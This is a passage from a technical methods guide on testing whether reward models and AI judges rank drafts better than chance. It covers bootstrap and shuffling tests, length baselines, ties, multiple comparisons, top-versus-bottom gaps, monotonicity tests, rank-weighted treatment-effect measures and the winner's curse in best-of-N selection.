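1. Record the number of correct pairs and the number of labelled pairs for each prompt.
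2. Draw 400 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and keep all the pairs of each prompt drawn.
3. Compute the accuracy of this resampled set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Resampling whole prompts keeps dependent pairs together. If one customer sent many of the prompts, the team should resample by customer instead. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) resample whole prompts to measure the quality of the outputs a reward model selects from a large pool, and they repeat the selection in every resample. To compare training methods, they train five copies with different random seeds and resample both seeds and prompts. Without multiple seeds, a team learns only whether one particular checkpoint is better, and the next training run might reverse the result.

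Shuffling tests whether the scores have any relation to quality within prompts, while the bootstrap estimates average accuracy and how much it might change with another sample of prompts. For example, a model that prefers long drafts might order 70% of pairs correctly on half the prompts, where users want detail, but only 30% on the other half, where they want brevity. Its average accuracy is 50%, yet the shuffling test would reject chance more than a fifth of the time, because the scores are related to quality, though in a way that is useless on average. The bootstrap interval would be wider and would usually include 50%. The bootstrap interval is the better main result for a decision about deployment, but it tends to be too narrow with only a few dozen prompts, and the shuffling test is then a useful check.

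### Stronger baselines than a coin

A reward model can score well above chance and still be less accurate than a simple baseline. On PPE's roughly 5,200 hard prompts, five of the trained reward models in Frick and colleagues' results, including one with 340 billion parameters, agreed with fewer human votes than NaiveVerbosityModel, whose name suggests that it looks only at length. The least accurate of the five, at 56.6%, would still be more than nine standard errors above chance. These five models may have learned more than a length rule captures, but their accuracy on this set gives no evidence of it.

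The team should run at least three other rankers on the same pairs. The first picks the longer draft. The second is a simple regression on surface features such as length, lists, headings and bold type, fitted only on training data. The third is the ranking model now in use. It also helps to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better draft is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, because a ranker that always picks the longer draft scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

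The comparison should be paired, since both rankers are scored on the same drafts with the same label errors. With one pair per prompt, the team can use McNemar's test, which applies the binomial test to the pairs that only one ranker gets right. Suppose the new model gets 223 of 400 pairs right and the length rule gets 215. They differ on 160 pairs, and the model is right on 84 of them and the length rule on 76. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 58% of the time. The model's accuracy is therefore significantly above chance but not significantly above the length rule's. With several pairs per prompt, the team can bootstrap prompts and compute the difference between the two accuracies in each resample.

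Testing two rankers on the same pairs helps most when the rankers are similar. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, retraining the same configuration changed the order of 15% to 19% of within-prompt pairs. If an old and a new model differ on 16% of 400 pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for two accuracies near 50% measured on separate sets of 400. Still, detecting a three-point gain with 90% probability would take nearly 1,900 prompts with one pair per prompt.

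### Ties, software and repeated attempts

Ties can push a model's accuracy below 50% even if it ranks better than chance on the other pairs. Zhou and Li count a pair as correct only if the right response gets the strictly higher score. Under this rule, a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge reached 43.8% when it rated responses one at a time and 58.2% when it compared all the responses in a list. Ties are a likely reason for the low score, since a judge that gives whole-number ratings will often give two responses the same one. A judge that ties on 20% of pairs and gets 55% of the others right scores 44%. Half credit for each tie would raise that to 54% and keep the chance level at 50%. The number of ties is also worth reporting, because a tied score can't be used to choose between two drafts.

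If raters label two drafts as equally good, neither order is correct, and the team can leave the pair out of the accuracy calculation. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues instead use a separate test for questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. They check whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

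The scoring software also adds some error. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a strong reward model whose accuracy on 985 prompts went from 76.4% to 77.6% when only the batch size (the number of texts processed together) changed. With poor handling of long or padded text, another model moved from 43.1% to 47.7%. The post calls an error of 1% to 3% unavoidable, which is more than the 0.72-point standard error in the running example. The team should fix the settings, score every draft once and store the scores, because rerunning the scorer until the result looks right would invalidate the test.

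That second model also shows why the test should be two-sided. Its name includes the word "cost", so a high score presumably marks a worse response, and an accuracy well below 50% may mean that the sign is wrong. A one-sided test for accuracy above 50% would record this only as a failure to beat chance. If the team reverses the sign because of the result, it needs fresh prompts to confirm the reversed ranking.

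Testing many models or checkpoints on the same set raises the chance of a false pass. If 20 models rank no better than chance and the tests are independent, at least one passes at the 5% level 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 models has to pass at the 0.25% level. With one pair per prompt, this requires an accuracy of about 57.6%, which the model in the example would usually not reach. With rankings of all eight drafts, about 52.2% is enough. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski widen their confidence intervals in the same way.

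Bonferroni is stricter than necessary for checkpoints from one training run, because they make many of the same mistakes. A shuffling test can account for this overlap. The team shuffles the labels of the drafts within each prompt, leaves all the models' scores in place, and records the highest accuracy any model achieves. After several thousand shuffles, it compares each model's accuracy on the original labels with these maxima. The test has to include every model and checkpoint the team tried, including those it abandoned early. Even then, the winner's measured accuracy is likely to be too high, and the audit set gives a fairer estimate.

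### How well accuracy predicts results

Whether a more accurate ranking model gives better results depends on how the team uses its scores. Accuracy and results are most closely linked in best-of-N selection within a prompt, where Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87. Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 in a synthetic experiment. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, treated each in turn as the true standard, and measured how much was lost by selecting responses with the others. Models with similar accuracy could still have quite different losses. Accuracy predicted the loss better when it was measured on more responses per prompt, even when the total number of responses stayed the same.

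In a small comparison from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), pairwise accuracy and best-of-four selection ranked three training methods in the same order. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows how pairwise accuracy affects the quality of the chosen attempt when a model picks the better of two recorded robot attempts at a task. Random choice gave an average progress score of 2.99, and perfect choice gave 3.80. Claude Haiku 4.5 ordered 64.9% of pairs correctly and reached 3.30, or 38% of the possible gain. It would have achieved only about 30% if its errors had been equally common on close and distant pairs, so its errors were more common on close pairs. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate, at 65.0%, but gained slightly less.

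Reinforcement learning weakens the link. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the rank correlation fell to 0.61 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the plateau covered benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5.

The weakest results come from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as the standard of true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in quality was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the improvement less well than accuracy on the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns of this problem and measures accuracy on the training prompts.

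One explanation, from Shang and colleagues' theory, is that training mostly raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average and that the language model already produces fairly often. Ranking two poor outputs in the wrong order therefore does little harm, although it lowers accuracy as much as any other error. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, because training might otherwise settle on it. A version of accuracy that did not penalize errors among below-average outputs usually predicted results better, but its correlations with them also stayed below 0.4.

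Some low correlations partly reflect which models the researchers compared. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and results after training, for reward models that write out their reasoning. On one of the benchmarks, their accuracies varied little, from 73% to 76%, which makes it hard to predict results from them. A measure that also took the models' stated reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95 on that benchmark. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of results, but across six reward models the rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. They tested about a thousand pairs per domain, which makes each model's accuracy fairly precise but doesn't make up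 for the small number of models.

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how people rate a language model trained with it. They used each of nine reward models to pick the preferred responses for training a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization, and visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the copies blind. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the copies' ratings better than the other measures did. Yet four of the nine copies were rated 1172 to 1176, no better than the 1178 of the model they started from, although their reward models had all agreed with more than half of the human votes on hard prompts. The best copy reached 1216. A reward model's accuracy in its poorer categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, so weak spots seemed to matter more.

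Filtering training data with one cut-off across prompts needs a test other than pairwise accuracy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version of a reward model to match the average human rating for each prompt and another without that target. The version without the target had higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version kept the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, the version without the target selected responses that were 0.12 points worse on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4.

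### Reporting a null result

If the model fails to beat chance, the confidence interval is needed as well as the significance result, because the test may have been too weak to detect a real difference. Suppose the model in the example ranks 204 of 400 pairs correctly, or 51.0%. The 95% interval runs from 46.1% to 55.9%, which corresponds to a true accuracy between 43.5% and 59.8% after correction for label noise. That range includes both 50% and the running example's 59.7%, so the test could not distinguish a useful model from a useless one.

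The same 51.0% would be much more informative if it came from complete rankings of all eight drafts. The interval would be about 49.6% to 52.4%, so the true accuracy would be at most 54.0% and the correlation at most about 0.13. To claim that a model is practically no better than chance, the team should decide before the test what margin around chance is too small to matter. An equivalence test supports the claim only if the 90% interval lies entirely inside that margin. The team should correct the interval using the lowest plausible label accuracy, because noisier labels could hide a larger effect.

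Ma and colleagues' results include both kinds of null. InternLM2-1.8B ranked 48.6% of 767 arts and entertainment pairs correctly, with an interval from 45.0% to 52.1%, but its intervals in the other two domains were wholly above 50%, so the failure is limited to one kind of prompt. PAL, a method for learning from people with differing preferences, stayed close to 50% in all three domains. Its percentages work out to 1,415 correct pairs out of 2,830, exactly half, with an interval from 48.2% to 51.8%. This is good evidence that this version of PAL had almost no ability to rank these pairs. It is weaker evidence about the method itself, because Ma and colleagues had to adapt it to data with only one question per user.

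After a null result, the team should also check that the test was working. They can run a ranking model with a good record on the same drafts, or add a few pairs in which one draft has an obvious fault. If these checks also fail, the cause may be mislabelled data, the wrong prompt format or truncated text. The report should state the number of prompts, pairs and ties, the agreement between raters, the interval before and after correction for label noise, and the smallest true accuracy that the test had a 90% chance of detecting. In the running example, with one pair per prompt, that accuracy is about 63.5%, well above the 59.7% the team hoped to find.

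## Comparing the top-ranked outputs with the bottom-ranked ones

Measuring pairwise accuracy uses labels on every kind of pair, including many in which the two scores are almost equal. A test that needs fewer labels uses only the drafts that the model ranks highest and lowest, where a real relation between score and quality should be easiest to find. It measures the top-versus-bottom separation, which is the difference in independently judged quality between the two groups.

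### The procedure

In the running example, with one draft from each end, the team would do the following:

1. Score all 3,200 drafts once and store the scores.
2. Write down how many drafts to take from each end, how to break ties, and what the raters will judge.
3. Take the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring draft for each prompt.
4. Give these drafts to raters in random order and without scores. Mix in other drafts for the same prompts, so that raters can't assume that one of any two is good and the other bad.
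5. Subtract the bottom draft's rating from the top draft's for each prompt, average the 400 differences, and resample whole prompts to get a 95% interval.
6. Compare the average with the averages that come from shuffling the scores within prompts.

How to shuffle depends on which drafts have ratings. If raters judged all eight, the team can reassign all eight scores as in the pairwise test. If raters judged only the top and bottom drafts, a full shuffle would often put an unrated draft at the top or bottom. The team can instead swap the labels "top" and "bottom" at random within each pair, which flips the sign of about half the 400 differences each time. The swap is justified because either sign would be equally likely if the scores had nothing to do with quality.

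The team has to fix the number of drafts it compares from each end before anyone sees the ratings. Suppose a model's scores are random and the team tries one, two, three and four drafts from each end, then reports whichever comparison looks best. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 13%. It stays below 20%, or four times 5%, because the four comparisons overlap.

### Why the groups must come from within prompts

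A model can produce a large gap between the top and bottom quarters of a single list of all 3,200 drafts even if it orders the eight drafts for each prompt at random. This would happen if it gave high scores to all drafts for easy prompts and low scores to all drafts for hard ones.

The scores from Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels overall, but 0.27 within prompts. Because most of the variance in both scores and labels lay between prompts, only about 0.06 of the overall correlation came from ordering responses to the same prompt. A judge that could not order responses to the same prompt, but had the same pattern across prompts, would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41. If its scores were normally distributed, the top quarter of the pooled list would be about 1.04 standard deviations better than the bottom quarter. Best-of-N selection with such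 a judge would still gain nothing, because it chooses among responses to the same prompt.

Pooling is the right choice when the scores will be used across prompts, for example to filter training data with one cut-off. The model may then need to tell easy prompts from hard ones. The pooled result still does not measure how well the model chooses among drafts for one prompt.

### How large a gap to expect

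Suppose that, within a prompt, score and true quality each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. If average quality rises in a straight line with the score, a draft with score s has expected quality ρs. The average quality of any group is therefore ρ times its average score.

For normally distributed scores, the average score in the top fraction p is

i(p) = φ(z) / p,

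where z is the cut-off that a fraction p of scores exceed and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. The top group then has average quality ρ·i(p), the bottom group has −ρ·i(p), and

expected gap = 2·ρ·i(p).

The value of i(p) is 0.80 for halves, 1.27 for quarters and 1.75 for tenths. With ρ = 0.3, the expected gaps are 0.48, 0.76 and 1.05 standard deviations of quality.

These figures assume a large pool of drafts for each prompt. With only eight drafts, the highest score averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gap between the top and bottom draft is 2 × 0.3 × 1.42, or 0.85. The expected gap between the top two and bottom two is 0.68, smaller than the 0.76 between the top and bottom quarters of a large pool.

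Taking fewer drafts from each end widens the gap between the two groups but leaves fewer ratings to average. The table shows both effects for the running example. Its figures are based on an assumed random error of 0.73 standard deviations in each draft's rating, which is enough to put 20% of randomly chosen pairs in the wrong order.

| Drafts from each end | Expected gap | Ratings for 400 prompts | Gap in standard errors | Gap in standard errors with only 800 ratings |
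|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 800 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1,600 | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2,400 | 10.9 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 3,200 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

If prompts are scarce and ratings are easy to get, two drafts from each end give the strongest test. When each prompt has many drafts, the best fraction is about 27% from each end. If ratings are the main constraint, it is better to compare only the top and bottom drafts for each prompt and use more prompts. In the last column, where the number of ratings is the same, comparing halves covers only 100 prompts and gives about half the separation of comparing single drafts.

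The team can also turn the measured gap back into a correlation by dividing it by 2.85, the average distance between the highest and lowest of eight scores. With one draft from each end, the 95% interval for a gap of 0.85 is about 0.69 to 1.02, which gives a correlation between 0.24 and 0.36. This works only if the gap is in standard deviations of true quality. The raw standard deviation of the ratings also includes the raters' errors, so using it would make the correlation look about 19% lower than it is.

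### Cheap detection, flattering accuracy

The same comparison works with a simple choice between two drafts. In the running example, the model orders 59.7% of random pairs correctly. When it compares its highest- and lowest-scoring drafts out of eight, it is right about 73% of the time. The model is the same in both tests, but the second set of pairs is easier because the scores are further apart. Two random drafts differ by 1.13 standard deviations of score on average, while the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight differ by 2.85.

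If labels are right 80% of the time, an accuracy of 73% will be observed as 64%. Distinguishing this from chance with 90% probability takes about 130 prompts with one pair each, compared with 775 for random pairs. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per label, so 130 labels would cost $13 to $91. The observed accuracy would be nearer 69% if raters made most of their mistakes on close pairs, as in the table above.

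The 73% overstates how accurate the model is in everyday use. Converting it to a correlation with the formula for random pairs gives 0.67, more than twice the true value. An ordinary correlation computed from only the top and bottom drafts is about 0.44, which is also too high because leaving out the middle drafts increases the spread of the scores. The model is right about 54% of the time when two drafts are next to each other in its ranking, and 53% of the time for the fourth and fifth.

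The result also depends on the number of drafts per prompt. With the same correlation of 0.3, the model would be right on 67% of top-versus-bottom pairs with four drafts and on 78% with sixteen. A report of this test should therefore give the number of drafts and the accuracy on both random and top-versus-bottom pairs.

### Gaps that come from a poor ranking

Suppose one of the eight drafts for each prompt stops mid-sentence and is on average 0.85 standard deviations worse than the others. If a model always ranks this draft last and orders the other seven at random, its top draft will beat its bottom one by 0.85 standard deviations on average and be better in 73% of cases, the same results as in the running example. But the model ranks the seven complete drafts no better than chance, and a rule that discards unfinished drafts would do as well.

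To check whether the model detects only unfinished drafts, the team also picks one of the six remaining drafts at random for each prompt and has it rated along with the top and bottom drafts. In the running example, the top draft is about 0.43 better than this middle draft, which is about 0.43 better than the bottom one. With the model that detects only unfinished drafts, the first difference is 0 and the second is 0.85. The extra 400 ratings are enough to tell these cases apart, since a difference of 0.43 is nearly five standard errors. The middle drafts can also serve as the ones mixed in to keep raters from guessing which drafts are extremes.

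The average of one random middle group can still hide a dip in quality. Quality might rise from the bottom group to the next, fall in the middle, and rise again at the top. Best-of-N selection might work well with such a model, but a filter that keeps the top 60% would admit drafts worse than some it rejects. To check, the team needs ratings for all eight drafts and a dose-response plot, which shows average quality for each rank or group of ranks, with the score as the "dose". Even with groups this fine, the plot can miss a failure confined to the top few percent of a much larger pool.

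A length effect can produce a smooth plot with no dip. If the score has a correlation of 0.8 with length, and length has a correlation of 0.375 with quality, the score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality even if the model has learned nothing else. The team should record the average length of the top, middle and bottom groups. It can also fit a line that predicts each prompt's difference in rating from its difference in length. The line's value at a length difference of zero estimates the gap between drafts of the same length. For example, if the top drafts are 100 words longer on average and each extra 100 words goes with a rating 0.4 higher, a gap of 0.85 shrinks to 0.45.

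Adjusting for length can remove part of the quality that the team wanted to measure, because length is sometimes a valid signal. For models that penalize length, as some did in Fein and colleagues' tests, the adjustment can widen the gap. Reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted figures lets readers see how much of the gap depends on length.

### Testing whether quality rises at every step

Finance researchers have long faced this problem when they sort shares into ten groups by some characteristic, such as past sensitivity to the market, and compare the returns of the top and bottom groups. *Monotonicity in asset returns* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) shows why this comparison can't establish that returns rise from each group to the next. In one simulation, expected returns rose overall but fell at every second group. When the steps between groups were largest, the difference between the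 top and bottom groups was still significant 77% of the time.

Their alternative, the monotonic relation test, uses the smallest step between neighboring groups. If even the smallest step is clearly positive, all the steps are. Adapted to drafts, the test works like this:

1. Compute the average quality of each group and the difference between each group and the one below it.
2. Record the smallest of these differences.
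3. Resample whole prompts and compute the differences again.
4. Subtract the original differences from the resampled ones, so that the resampled data represent a flat relation plus chance, and record the smallest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of these minima that exceed the original one.

In the simulation with falls at every second group, this test almost never declared a steady rise. It was also less likely to detect a real rise than the top-versus-bottom test. With ten equally spaced groups and the largest steps, it did so 84% of the time, compared with 97%. Patton and Timmermann add two measures, the sum of all upward steps and the sum of all downward steps, to help distinguish a test too weak to detect a steady rise from a relation that both rises and falls.

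A comparison of the top and bottom groups can disagree with a monotonic relation test on real data. For US Treasury bills with maturities from two to eleven months, the return premium was significantly higher at the long end than at the short end. But the premium fell between nine and ten months, and the monotonic relation test found no steady rise.

Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, found a serious flaw in the method. It tests a steady rise against a relation that is flat or falling everywhere, and leaves out relations that rise in some places and are flat or falling in others. The test's threshold is therefore set for the case where every step is flat. In that case the smallest of ten differences is usually clearly negative by chance, so the threshold is very low. With ten independent steps, the smallest can be negative by as much as 0.65 standard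 errors and still pass. If nine steps are steep and one is flat, only the flat one is likely to fail, and the test wrongly finds a steady rise with probability up to 0.05 to the power of 1/10, or 74%. In Romano and Wolf's simulations the error rate reached about 70%.

They recommend a simpler test for general use, which requires each step to be significantly positive on its own at the ordinary one-sided 5% level. The team doesn't need to correct for testing several steps, because every step must pass. In an application to shares of mid-sized firms in five groups, the weakest step was 1.33 standard errors, far above the monotonic relation test's critical value of 0.13 but below the simpler test's 1.67. The monotonic relation test is still useful, and more powerful, when there is good reason to believe that the relation goes in one direction throughout and only the direction is unknown, but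 a team can't assume this of a ranking model.

The stricter test passes only when the steps between groups are large, so it works better with fewer groups. In the running example, with all 3,200 drafts rated, the expected step between the fourth and fifth ranks is only 0.09, about one standard error, so it would appear reversed about one time in seven. Although the true relation rises throughout, about half of all plots with eight separate ranks would have at least one step in the wrong direction, and the stricter test would pass well under 1% of the time.

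If the team instead groups the ranks in twos, the three steps are 0.25, 0.19 and 0.25, each at least three standard errors. The same test then passes about nine times in ten. Romano and Wolf found a similar change when they halved the number of steps from ten to five. The team has to choose the grouping before it sees the ratings, because choosing a grouping for making the plot rise would invalidate the test.

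### Measures that use the whole ranking

The ratings for all eight drafts can also go into one number that doesn't depend on a cut-off. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) develops a family of such measures for a different problem, deciding who should get a treatment or see an advertisement first. A scoring rule ranks people by how much they are likely to benefit. For each fraction u, the targeting operator characteristic is the average benefit among the top fraction u minus the average benefit for everyone. Its curve, plotted against u, ends at zero because the top 100% is everyone.

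Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so researchers have to estimate its benefit from a trial. Ranking drafts is easier because raters can judge every draft directly, so the curve shows how much better the top one, two or three drafts are than the average of all eight. The next table compares the running example with the model that only detects an unfinished draft.

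| Top drafts included | Running example: quality of the last draft added | Running example: curve | Unfinished-draft detector: curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.43 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +0.26 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +0.05 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 6 | −0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 7 | −0.26 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 8 | −0.43 | 0 | 0 |

The two models have the same gap between top and bottom, but the running example's curve falls steadily from 0.43, while the detector's is flat at 0.11. The detector's only gain comes from avoiding the unfinished draft, so the gain is the same no matter how many of the other drafts the team keeps.

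A rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of this curve. Yadlowsky and colleagues compare two sets of weights. The area under the curve, which they call AUTOC, weights every point equally. The top draft counts the most because it is part of the average at every point. With eight drafts, its weight is 1.72 and the last draft's is −0.88. The Qini coefficient, which comes from marketing, multiplies each point by u before averaging, so the drafts' weights fall in a straight line from 0.44 for the top draft to −0.44 for the bottom one.

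For the running example, AUTOC is 0.20 and the Qini coefficient is 0.074. For the unfinished-draft detector, AUTOC is more than half lower, at 0.093, and the Qini coefficient is a little more than a third lower, at 0.047. AUTOC is therefore the better choice for a team that will keep only the best draft, while the Qini coefficient suits a filter that discards the worst drafts or keeps a large share.

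The choice of measure also affects how easily the test finds a signal. Yadlowsky and colleagues simulated 400 people ranked by a perfect scoring rule, 10,000 times for each of three cases. When the treatment helped at least half the people, by different amounts, linear weights tended to give the stronger signal. When it helped only a tenth of them, AUTOC did better. The team should pick one measure before it sees the results, for the same reason that it fixes the number of drafts from each end.

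To test the result, Yadlowsky and colleagues repeatedly draw half the sample without replacement and recompute the measure. The standard deviation of these values estimates the measure's standard error. For the 400 prompts, this means drawing 200 prompts with all their drafts each time. The method assumes the scoring rule was fixed before the evaluation. It averages over all possible orders of tied drafts, which helps with judges that use only a few score values. The researchers found no significant evidence of differing benefits in two large blood-pressure trials, but strong evidence in a marketing trial.

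A null result can occur because the treatment helps everyone about equally or because the rule fails to find the people it helps more. The same ambiguity arises with drafts. If all eight are nearly equal in quality, even a perfect ranking model produces a small gap in rating points. The team should report how much quality varies within prompts, so that readers don't blame the model for a small gap when the drafts barely differ.

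Sorted-group effects give a separate average for each group rather than one overall number. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2017) sort people into groups by predicted benefit, estimate the average benefit in each group, and test whether the groups differ. The equivalent for drafts is to group them by rank and average the quality of each group. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to groups formed with any scoring rule and doesn't assume that the averages rise from one group to the next. A significant difference between groups is therefore evidence that the scores carry information, but not that average quality rises steadily across the groups.

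*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) describes a companion step, classification analysis, which compares the characteristics of the people in the different groups. Applied to drafts, it would compare the length, formatting and topic of the top and bottom groups, and might reveal that an apparent gap in quality mostly reflects a difference in length. The paper also addresses the problem of using the same data for both training and testing. A team with only 400 labelled prompts might train on half and test on the other half, but a different random split would give a different result. Averaging over many splits makes the estimate more stable, and the paper derives intervals for such averages. These intervals describe the training method over repeated splits, so a team that wants to validate one finished model still needs prompts that were not used to train it.

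### Quintile gaps in CorrectGuard

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (October 2026) use groups of this kind in *CorrectGuard*, a study of guardrails, which are filters that flag harmful or manipulative inputs to an AI system. They trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guardrail's decision is correct, for use where privacy rules prevent people from reading the inputs. They tested these models on 13 datasets, holding out each in turn and training on the others.

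For each held-out dataset, they sorted the decisions by estimated probability, divided them into fifths, and measured how often the guardrail was right in each fifth. They then averaged the results over the datasets. The gap between the top and bottom fifths, averaged over three guardrails, was about 29 percentage points for a fine-tuned version of the Phi-4 language model and about 28 points for a small neural network that uses embeddings. Phi-4's largest gap was about 37 points, with the guardrail GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B.

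Forming the fifths within each dataset prevents easy datasets from filling the top group and hard datasets from filling the bottom one. It doesn't separate easy inputs from hard ones within a dataset, but that isn't necessary because each input has only one decision and the aim is to find the inputs on which the guardrail fails.

A gap of 29 points corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22. The three guardrails were right about 65% of the time on average, so the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome is about 48 points, and the correlation follows from the formula for the expected gap, with i(p) = 1.40 for fifths. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because the guardrails' accuracy differs between datasets. Where a guardrail is right 95% of the time, even a perfect ranking would produce a gap of only 25 points, since 75% of the decisions in the bottom fifth would still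 be correct. Such datasets lower the average gap however good the ranking is.

All 15 combinations of guardrail and model had a positive gap, but accuracy rose at every step in only nine, including all three with Phi-4. Chance can reverse a small step, as in the plots with eight ranks, so the six exceptions don't prove that the underlying relation reverses anywhere. For the same reason, the nine rising curves don't establish that it rises everywhere. Showing that would require testing each step with standard errors that allow for differences between datasets.

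AUROC, which uses the whole ranking, separates the two leading models more clearly than the gap between the top and bottom fifths, which is nearly equal for both. AUROC is pairwise accuracy for pairs with one right and one wrong decision. Faulkner and colleagues report an average AUROC over the three guardrails of 0.76 for Phi-4 and 0.70 for the embedding network.

The probabilities were much less reliable than the order. Even in the best case, the average mismatch between estimated and actual accuracy was about 20 percentage points. Comparing the top and bottom groups cannot reveal this problem, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the groups unchanged. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the models to decide which guardrail decisions to trust and which to send for further checks, but advise against using the probabilities to estimate a guardrail's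 overall accuracy.

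## What best-of-N selection finds at the top of the ranking

Best-of-N selection keeps only the highest-scoring draft, so a model that ranks well on average can still choose a poor one. Drawing more drafts makes this failure more likely to show, because it pushes selection further into the extreme top of the ranking.

### The winner's curse in one selection

In the running example, the highest of eight scores averages 1.42 standard deviations above the prompt's mean. If scores and quality are jointly normal, a draft with a standardized score of z has an expected standardized quality of ρ·z, so the winning draft is on average 0.43 standard deviations better than the prompt's mean. A team that treated the winners' standardized scores as their quality would overstate the gain from selection more than threefold.

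The gap arises because picking the highest score favors responses with large positive errors as well as good ones. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error. With a correlation of 0.3, quality accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the variance in the scores, and error accounts for the other 91%. The winner's average lead over the mean splits in the same proportions. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, that lead is 4.75, of which 0.43 is quality and 4.32 is error.

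This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-N selection. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows more generally that when a decision picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If all eight drafts were equally good and each score had an unbiased error, the top score would still be 1.42 error standard deviations too high on average. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their original simulation.

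Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards the average before using it, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the running example, the team would multiply each standardized score by 0.3, so the winner's 1.42 becomes 0.43. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that a paper published a year later overlaps heavily with theirs and also uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data.

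Shrinking every score by the same factor corrects the forecast but leaves the same draft on top. Shrinking changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. The score of a draft that a judge has rated once should shrink more than that of a draft rated ten times, so the first draft may lose its lead.

### Judging the winners again

Shrinkage needs a good estimate of ρ, so it is safer to measure the winners' quality by having raters judge them afresh, without seeing the scores. Errors in the model's scores helped decide which drafts won, so these errors are positive on average among the winners. The new raters' errors did not affect the selection, so they still average zero among the winners, and the average new rating is an unbiased estimate of the winners' quality.

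For each of the 400 prompts, the team could collect ratings for the winning draft and for one draft picked at random from the eight. With the rating error assumed earlier, 0.73 standard deviations per draft, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.08. The expected difference is 0.43, with a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.59. This comparison takes at most 800 ratings and doesn't depend on a normal distribution.

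The new judgments have to be independent of the ranking model's errors, and a second judge model's judgments often aren't. Suppose the second judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with the ranking model's errors. The ranking model overrates the winning drafts, so the second judge overrates them too, by about 0.41 on average. The measured gain would be 0.83, almost twice the true value.

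New ratings are also no longer independent once the team uses them to select drafts. If raters judge the top three drafts for each prompt and the team keeps the highest-rated one, that draft's rating is again too high on average.

### From score quantiles to the value of N drafts

The rule that expected quality is ρ·z assumes that quality rises linearly across the whole range of scores. We can drop this assumption by replacing each score with its quantile u, the share of drafts for the same prompt that score lower. A draft at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the drafts the generating model would produce. The average true quality of drafts at quantile u, written Q(u), can then have any shape.

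The highest of N independent drafts lies below quantile u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, N·u^(N−1). The average quality of the winner is therefore

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this identity, which Khalaf and colleagues also use. The identity implies that selection quickly comes to depend on the very highest scores as the number of drafts grows. With 8 drafts, 8% of winners come from the top 1% of scores. With 64 drafts, 47% do, although that top 1% contributes almost nothing to an average over random pairs.

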